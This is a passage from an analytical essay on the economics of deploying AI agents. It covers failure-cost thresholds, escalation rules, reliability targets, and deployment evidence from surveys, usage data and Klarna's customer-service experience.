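The same spread can shrink the role of a slower, more reliable agent. Suppose the figures are swapped, so that the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chat assistant succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent costs $8.50 more to use. The agent is then worth using on any dispute where a failure costs more than $85. That covers every dispute if failures cost $100 each, but only a tenth of the disputes in the mix. Alpay and Alpay's claim that the agent's share of tasks grows with the weight of the tail is therefore guaranteed to hold only if failures don't become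 cheaper on any other tasks.

Even so, this office saves more when failure costs vary. Using the agent on the costly tenth saves an average of $7.35 per dispute across all disputes, compared with $1.50 when every failure cost $100 and the agent handled everything. For any office that picks the cheaper option for each task, the saving over always using the chat assistant is never negative, and where it is positive, it changes linearly with the failure cost. Spreading failure costs around the same average can therefore raise the average saving but can't lower it.

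The tail of failure costs for agents seems to be getting fatter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes a progression from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Growing use explains some of this, because the worst case tends to get worse as the number of cases rises, even if the risk per task is constant. But people are also giving AI systems more authority, and an agent that can issue a $50,000 credit could lose that much in a single mistake.

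### When the agent fails on the costly disputes

So far, the agent has been equally reliable on both kinds of dispute. Suppose it succeeds on 85% of the cheap ones and 35% of the costly ones, perhaps because large contracts have more complicated pricing. Its average success rate is still 80%, but its failures now cost far more:

0.9 × 15% × $20 + 0.1 × 65% × $820 = $2.70 + $53.30 = $56.00

Multiplying the 20% failure rate by the $100 average gives only $20. The missing $36 comes from the covariance between success and failure cost, a measure of how far they move together:

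expected failure cost = (1 − mean R) × mean C_f − Cov(R, C_f)

Here the covariance is −$36, because success is less common where failure is expensive. Putting it into the comparison gives a corrected threshold:

R* = mean R_chat + [K + Cov(R_chat, C_f) − Cov(R_agent, C_f)] / mean C_f

The accountant is right 90% of the time on both kinds of dispute, so the chat assistant's covariance is zero. The threshold is 0.90 + (−8.50 + 36)/100, or 117.5%. That figure is hard to use because the agent's covariance would shrink as the agent improved.

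An easier method is to weight each dispute by its failure cost when calculating the success rates, which makes the original formula exact. The agent's weighted success rate is 44%, which is 37.5 points below the unchanged threshold of 81.5%. Using the agent for all disputes would lose $37.50 per dispute.

When disputes are sorted by cost, this agent is better than the one that succeeds 80% of the time on everything. It gains $7.50 on each cheap dispute, or $6.75 averaged over all disputes, compared with $5.85 for the other agent. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that, between agents with equal accuracy, an office can safeguard the tasks where one fails if those tasks are identifiable, but not if the failures fall on different tasks from run to run.

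The spread of failure costs changes the result only if the accountant and the agent differ in how their failures are split between cheap and costly disputes. Costly disputes may be hard for the accountant too. If the accountant's success rate were 95% on cheap disputes and 45% on costly ones, the average would still be 90%, but the weighted rate would fall to 54%. The gap between accountant and agent would again be ten points, and using the agent for everything would lose $1.50, as in the original example.

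Mazeika and colleagues' results can be weighted this way. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. The gap could mean that Manus does better on cheaper projects, but it could also be chance, because 2.5% is only six projects, and six picked at random from a set with such uneven prices would often be worth less than average.

Later results give no reason to expect the pattern everywhere. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the same set of projects. The newer models' success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding and art projects in minutes. Since longer projects probably cost more, the agents' success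 may have little to do with price. On software tasks, however, METR found that agents do worse as tasks get longer, so an office has to measure the relationship between price and success in its own work.

### How well can an office know its threshold?

An office has to estimate its average failure cost from a sample of disputes. Alpay and Alpay calculate the resulting uncertainty in R* with the delta method, which multiplies the uncertainty in the average by the rate at which R* changes with it:

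margin for R* = 1.96 × |K| / mean² × standard error of the mean

In the $20 and $820 mix, failure costs have a standard deviation of $240. If the office estimates the mean failure cost from 100 randomly chosen disputes, the standard error is 240/√100, or $24. The 95% margin of error for the threshold R* is then 1.96 × 8.50/100² × 24, or 0.04, so R* is 0.815 ± 0.04. The agent's success rate of 0.80 is inside that range, so the office can't tell from this sample whether to use the agent for every dispute.

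The delta method treats the curve of R* as a straight line, which is a rough approximation for a sample this small. The 95% interval for the average failure cost is about $53 to $147, and putting those figures into the threshold formula gives 74% to 84%. Testing directly whether the average is above the $85 break-even is simpler, but it would take about 1,000 disputes, even if the office knew both success rates perfectly.

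For an office that wants to be careful, Alpay and Alpay propose a "robust rule" that replaces the estimated average failure cost with a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true average probably exceeds. The rule is conservative, as they describe it, only if K is positive, because a lower failure cost then raises the threshold. If K is negative, the rule lowers the threshold, contrary to their intent.

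| Average failure cost used | Minimum success rate | Use the agent at 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 95% bound, $61 | 76% | Yes |
| Estimate, $100 | 81.5% | No |
| Upper 95% bound, $139 | 84% | No |

An office that follows the supposedly cautious rule would accept an agent that it would have rejected using the plain estimate. An office with a quick agent should use the upper bound.

Alpay and Alpay also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution but needs a known maximum cost. With a maximum of $820 and 100 disputes, its margin is just over $100. This puts the lower bound slightly below zero, where the formula no longer makes sense. The office would need about 650 disputes to get the margin that the ordinary method gives with 100.

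None of these methods helps if the sample contains no expensive disputes. Suppose a failure costs $80,020 in one dispute in a thousand and $20 in the rest, so the average is again $100. About 90% of samples of 100 disputes would contain only $20 disputes. From such a sample, the office would estimate an average of $20 and a threshold of 47.5%, with a margin of zero.

Other kinds of cost have the same problem. *Regression to the Tail* (2020), a study of Olympic budgets, found that the Games had gone over budget by 172% on average. Fitting three types of heavy-tailed curve to the same data gave estimates of about 172%, 259% and 746% for the true average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average death toll for wars with more than 10,000 deaths is three to four times the observed average. Most office mistakes have natural limits that wars don't, such as the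 size of the contract.

An office can also limit the damage in advance. *Regression to the Tail* advises cities that can't afford the likely overruns either to find ways to "cut the tail" or not to host the Games. The invoice office can do the equivalent by capping the credit an agent may issue and sending larger disputes to the accountant.

### Sorting and Chow's rule

The theory of dividing cases between a machine and a person is much older than AI agents. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the rule as declining whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

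*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds that separating cases to answer from cases to decline only makes sense if declining is worse than a correct answer and better than an error.

The task-level threshold is Chow's rule with two changes. In the simplest version of his rule, declining always costs the same. Later versions, such as the one in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), let that cost vary from case to case. It has to vary here because the accountant sometimes makes mistakes too. Passing a dispute to the accountant costs $12.00 in time and friction plus a 10% chance of a failure. Keeping it with the agent costs $3.50 plus the agent's own chance of a failure, 1 − p:

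3.50 + (1 − p) × C_f ≤ 12.00 + 0.10 × C_f

Solving for p gives p ≥ 0.90 − 8.50/C_f, the same as R*(t).

The rule combines the stakes with the chance of success. An agent that is 95% likely to get an $820 dispute right should handle it, because the minimum is 89.0%. One that is 40% likely to get a $20 dispute right should pass it on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a blunter rule, under which the agent asks a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over a set limit. This sends some trivial cases to a person, such as an email that can't be recalled but would do at most $20 of harm. Its advantage is that two of the three tests don't depend on the agent's confidence.

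Many versions of the rule assume that the person is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set the cutoff at 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a person's labour to the cost of an error. If the invoice office made the same assumption about its accountant, the agent's minimum on an $820 dispute would be 99.0% instead of 89.0%, and it would approach 100% as the stakes rose. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption and studies a small model that can hand its work to a larger model that succeeds with probability q. His cutoff for finished work is q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error, so the cutoff approaches q as L rises.

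Shaikh's cutoff also falls once the agent has drafted the memo. Before the agent starts on a $100 dispute, the cutoff is 81.5%. After the draft, the $3.50 for the agent is already spent and passing the dispute on would cost another $12.00, so the cutoff is 0.90 − 12/100, or 78%. An office that can judge a dispute in advance should therefore set a slightly higher cutoff than one that waits for the draft.

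### What sorting requires

To sort tasks by stakes, the office needs a rough estimate of what a mistake would cost before it starts the work. The amount in dispute, which is already on the invoice, is a good starting point. The office doesn't need the agent to predict its own failures, which it does unreliably.

The sorting needn't be perfect. With the agent that succeeds on 80% of both kinds of dispute, the office would still gain if it mistook up to 80% of the costly disputes for cheap ones. With the agent that succeeds on only 35% of the costly disputes, the limit is about 15%. Sorting also takes time, and if it took a minute per dispute, the gain would fall by $1.

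Sorting by the agent's confidence is harder. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then let it act or defer to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or defer when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. Two models would have deferred more often than not even at 100%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted this cutoff.

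The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also poor, and were too high in 66% of the cases tested. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Another model, trained on worked examples of the calculation, chose correctly almost 100% of the time when it was told its likely accuracy, and about 84% of the time when it wasn't.

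Shaikh proves that the loss from acting on a wrong estimate depends on how badly calibrated the estimate is, and argues that improving calibration helps more than refining the rule for handing over. But the estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cutoff a case falls. If the cutoff is 80%, it makes no difference whether the agent's true chance of success is 88% or 96%.

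Separate cutoffs can also make up for bad probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single cutoff is no longer the best if those estimates contain errors, and that a separate cutoff for each class worked better on remote-sensing images. The invoice office could set one cutoff for price errors and another for damaged goods, based on how often the agent had been right about each.

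Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents' actions: a person should step in exactly when the expected loss avoided is at least the cost of stepping in. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, controls based on this rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Their risk score was weak, ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time. It may still have been useful because it put most weight on whether an action could be undone. The researchers used their own rules to assign losses, rather than insurance claims, so the 72% figure depends on how accurate those rules are.

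### Does high-stakes work need 99.9% reliability?

*New Paper*, a blog post by the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their reliability tests, argues that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for reliability to become "a non-issue". This is much higher than any threshold calculated so far. The researchers doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that accuracy.

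In the formula, the agent's minimum success rate, R*, approaches the alternative's success rate as failures become more expensive. If a quick agent is competing with an accountant who is right 90% of the time, the minimum never goes above 90%, even if a mistake costs a million dollars. Requiring 99.9% would keep the work with the accountant, who fails a hundred times as often as that standard allows.

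This matters because people are often far from perfect at high-stakes work. The clinician in the chest X-ray example was right in only 44.7% of cases, so a system that was right 80% of the time would be a great improvement if its mistakes were no more harmful.

But comparing the agent with one unaided accountant is unrealistic when a mistake costs a million dollars, because the office would pay for more checks. Suppose each additional check by a colleague costs $10 and catches 90% of the remaining errors. The table shows how many checks are worth paying for and the success rate an unattended agent would need to compete.

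| Failure cost | Checks worth paying for | Success rate with those checks | Agent's minimum against the checked work | Agent's minimum against unchecked work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 90% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| $1,000 | 1 | 99% | 97.2% | 89.2% |
| $10,000 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| $100,000 | 3 | 99.99% | 99.95% | 89.99% |

The agent's required reliability does reach 99.9% at high stakes when the alternative is the best available process, so the Princeton figure is reasonable for work that people already do with layers of checking. The table overstates how much extra reviewers help, since a third reviewer will often miss the same mistake as the first two. If extra checks stopped helping at 99% reliability, the agent would never need more than 99%.

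In some fields, even 99.999% would be far too low. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A system that failed catastrophically once every 100,000 hours would have 10,000 such failures in a billion hours. The right standard depends on how good the existing system is, and no single range applies to both aircraft and invoice processing.

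The Princeton researchers have a better argument about rare disasters. They treat safety as a fixed requirement rather than part of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% can still have a good average. Expected cost includes such harm only if someone has estimated its size and frequency, and a sample of 100 disputes is usually too small for that.

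Average cost is also misleading when a single loss could bankrupt the office. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million adds only $100 to the expected cost of a task, but a small company bankrupted by that loss would get no benefit from later tasks. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could also cause the same error in thousands of offices on the same day.

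Insurers deal with this by charging more than the expected loss. Xu and colleagues' premium adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In the $20 and $820 mix, that average is $180 per dispute with the chat assistant and $340 with the agent that succeeds 80% of the time. If the charge were 5% of that average, using the agent for everything would lose $9.50 per dispute instead of $1.50. Using the agent only for cheap disputes would leave the average at $180, so the office would keep its full $5.85 gain.

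An office that did require 99.9% would also struggle to show that an agent had reached it. The rule that called for 57 correct memos in a row would call for about 3,000 at 99.9% and about 300,000 at 99.999%.

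## Do organisations deploy agents where the calculation says they should?

A quick agent can be much less reliable than the chat assistant and still be worth using if mistakes do little harm, but only slightly less reliable if they do serious harm. Organisations that follow the calculation would therefore use agents first for work where mistakes do little harm, results are quick to check and the agent saves a lot of time. Where mistakes do serious harm, they would keep the agent's runs short or have a person review the results. Organisations broadly do this, although few seem to have done the calculation.

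### What teams running agents reported

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about agents in full or trial use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Practice | Share | Answers |
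|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| It takes fewer than 5 | 47% | 60 |
| A response time of minutes or longer is acceptable | 66% | 53 |
| The main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| People check whether the results are correct | 74% | 31 |
| Another AI model judges the results | 52% | 31 |

Short runs make the invoice office's 81.5% threshold much easier to reach. If any mistake ruins the work, each step has to succeed 99.6% of the time in a 50-step run, but only 98% in a ten-step run and 96% in a five-step run.

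The teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. Several told Pan and colleagues that they gave agents to their own staff first, because errors there matter less and an expert is nearby. One agent that investigates software faults can only read the live system and write a report for an engineer. Agents that deal with customers often follow a fixed sequence of actions and need a person's approval at critical steps. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it worked in an isolated test environment with strict checks on its output.

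Finance and banking, where failures can be expensive, was one of the most common fields, at 44% of systems. Using agents there can still make sense, because a bank can limit them to low-stakes internal work, and a large saving can justify an expensive failure. Interviewed teams said that agents taking several minutes were still about ten times faster than people, and that computing cost almost nothing compared with the pay of doctors or senior engineers. Saving time was the main reason for building agents. Among the survey's deployed systems, 80% were meant to raise productivity and only 12% to reduce risk.

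Most teams had not measured the inputs to the formula. Only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests. In insurance, a team may learn that its agent was wrong only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. These teams may have chosen suitable work through caution and trial and error, without knowing how far their agents were above or below the threshold.

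Reliability was the main obstacle to wider use. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Teams reported more errors as tasks became more complex, and said older company systems restricted what an agent could do.

The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The sample also excludes agents that never reached users. Among teams that had compared their agent with an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, but teams that preferred the alternative would often have had no agent to report. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so step limits have probably loosened since.

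### Which actions people hand over

Usage records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's API. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

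By this calculation, agents should be used first in software, because a programmer can test a change before releasing it and undo it afterwards. A simpler explanation for their use there is that programmers built the first agents, and built them for their own work.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, so it is a poor guide to how many tasks carry an irreversible risk. If agents took 20 actions per task and at most one was irreversible, 16% of tasks would include one. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the invoice agent does that in every dispute. Long coding jobs also lower the figure, because they add many actions to the sample that are easy to undo.

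One result goes against the prediction. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where agents are more likely to fail. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes labelled actions as involving people when they didn't.

Part of the reason may be that approving every action takes longer as the number of actions grows, while watching the work and stepping in when necessary does not. Users of Claude Code seem to move from approving to watching as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. This approach suits code, which somebody can review before it goes live, better than credit memos, because the email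 may already have gone by the time the accountant interrupts.

The tasks people hand over are also becoming more valuable. Anthropic compared the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. If the invoice office's failure cost rose by 25%, the agent's minimum success rate would rise from 81.5% to 83.2% if savings stayed the same, but wouldn't change if savings also rose by 25%.

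Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is reasonable evidence that the staff could have delegated more, though Anthropic sells Claude Code and Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

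A second comparison is weaker. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, whereas only 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted about 42 minutes or more. Anthropic warns that the two figures measure different things. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. At the invoice office's threshold, Ord's rule would limit Opus 4.5 to tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and an agent several times faster than a person would finish those in well under 42 minutes.

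### Klarna's partial return to people

In 2024, the payments company Klarna introduced an AI customer service agent, laid off workers and paused hiring. It said the agent could do the work of 700 people. In May 2025, it began hiring people for customer service again and promised that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna's own figures were favourable throughout. According to CX Dive (2025), a news site for the customer-service industry, Klarna said its service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, with customer satisfaction steady. Most purchases presumably lead to no contact with customer service, so the cost per transaction is not the cost of answering a customer. The period also starts before the agent's launch, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

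Klarna also claimed that the agent handled two-thirds of inquiries, improved response times by 82% and reduced repeat issues by 25%. The two-thirds figure can't serve as a success rate, because the agent can handle an inquiry without resolving it. CX Dive reports that by November 2025 Klarna was claiming that the agent had saved $60 million and was doing the work of 853 people.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave a different account of quality. He told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and an agent that couldn't handle complicated questions.

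Both accounts can be right. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the agent as with its human staff, but if the agent answers the simple questions and people get the rest, the agent may still be worse than people at the same questions. Leggett also suspected that part of the saving came from human staff working faster with AI tools. If so, some of the gains Klarna attributed to the agent came from something closer to a chat assistant.

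The published accounts aren't enough to determine how much Klarna saved. The table shows its spending on customer service and operations alongside the growth of the business, with all changes measured from a year earlier.

| Quarter | Service and operations cost | Change in cost | Active customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $50 million | +19% | +32% | +26% |
| April–June 2026 | $58 million | +14% | +8% | +27% |

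The 2026 costs come from Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the value of purchases rose by 18% in that quarter. Service costs therefore fell by about 3% per dollar of purchases but rose by about 5% per active customer. Klarna could still have saved $60 million even though its spending went up, because the claimed saving is relative to what it would have spent without the agent.

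Klarna mainly changed how it divided the work between AI and people. heise online's *After AI offensive* notes that its customers had never had to rely on AI alone, since several thousand human service workers remained. Leggett expected simple inquiries to become fully automated and more nuanced ones to go to people, as they would in an office that sorts tasks by difficulty or stakes.

Siemiatkowski's remark about cost can be put into the formula. Klarna earns about $34 a year in revenue from each active customer and keeps about 43% of it after processing, credit losses and funding, so a lost customer costs it roughly $14 a year. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose the agent saves $3 per contact, a human worker resolves 90% of contacts, and each failure costs $5 because the customer gets in touch again. The agent then needs to resolve only 30% of contacts to break even. If one failure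 in ten also drives a customer away for five years, the average failure costs about $12.20 and the break-even rate rises to about 65%. An agent that resolves half its contacts would therefore save money if no customers left, but lose money if they left at this rate.

### How often projects disappoint

Fortune cited an IBM survey of chief executives alongside Klarna's change of course. In the survey, about one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. This result is a poor basis for estimating how many agents fall below their threshold. The survey covers AI projects of every kind, and a project that promised a 30% return and delivered 10% would count as a disappointment even though it made money. The executives were also judging their own companies' projects, and IBM sells help with making such projects work.

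### When customers pay for the mistakes

A company can also do the calculation correctly but reach the wrong answer because it counts only its own losses. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this will become common because computing keeps making automation cheaper, while checking the work still takes human time and experience, which are limited. The amount of work agents can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can check. Companies under pressure to compete release the rest unchecked, keeping the gains while some of the harm falls on others.

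If a company bears only a share s of the average failure cost, the threshold it calculates for itself is:

company's R* = R_chat + K / (s × mean C_f)

Suppose a wrong memo costs the invoice office $30 and its customers $70, in wasted time and money they should have received. If the office counts only its own losses, the threshold falls from 81.5% to 61.7% (0.90 − 8.50/30), and the agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes easily.

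The office also no longer has a reason to check. The table compares the chat assistant, the unchecked agent, and the agent with the 5.4-minute check that was best when the office bore the full $100.

| Cost per dispute | Paid by the office | Paid by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | $15.00 | $7.00 | $22.00 |
| Agent, unchecked | $9.50 | $14.00 | $23.50 |
| Agent, checked for 5.4 minutes | $12.71 | $4.63 | $17.34 |

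Using the agent unchecked is the cheapest option for the office, even though it has the highest total cost for everyone combined. The office bears $30 of the $100 cost of each failure, so even a shorter check would cost it more than it saved. It would start doing very brief checks if its share rose above about $36.

This is the argument for liability, which Catalini and colleagues recommend along with public investment in ways of checking. If the office had to compensate its customers in full, the checked agent would become its cheapest option. When a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's advice, it moved part of the cost of the failure back to the company, but only for a passenger who brought a case. Customers who leave also impose some of the cost on the company, without going to court.

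A company that ignores its customers' losses will accept quick, careless agents, but it will also reject slow, careful ones. Suppose a slower agent costs $8.50 more per dispute than the chat assistant but is right 99% of the time. If the office counts everyone's losses, the agent must be right at least 98.5% of the time, so it is just worth using. If the office counts only its own losses, the minimum rises to 118%, which no agent can reach.

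*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is a theoretical model and doesn't measure how much unchecked work companies release. Its account of early adoption fits the evidence, since the first popular AI products produced things a person can check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. The model would also predict the drop in human involvement from 87% on simple tasks to 67% on complex ones, though experienced users who watch the agent instead of approving each action could produce the same drop. But most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey were still paying people to check the work, in a year when they could have saved money by stopping.

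Catalini and colleagues expect this checking to weaken. Using one AI system to check another is tempting but risky, because the two may share blind spots. The interviewed teams that used AI judges seem to have been aware of the risk, because they all kept human review as well. Some sent the judge's low-confidence cases to experts and also sampled the high-confidence ones.

People may also become worse at checking. Experts learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work as juniors, and companies give that work to agents first. A company that stops training juniors saves money now, but its whole industry later has too few good checkers. If the next accountant took an average of 8 minutes to find an error instead of 4, the cost of the checked agent would rise from $17.34 to $21.24 per dispute, removing most of its saving over the $22.00 chat assistant.
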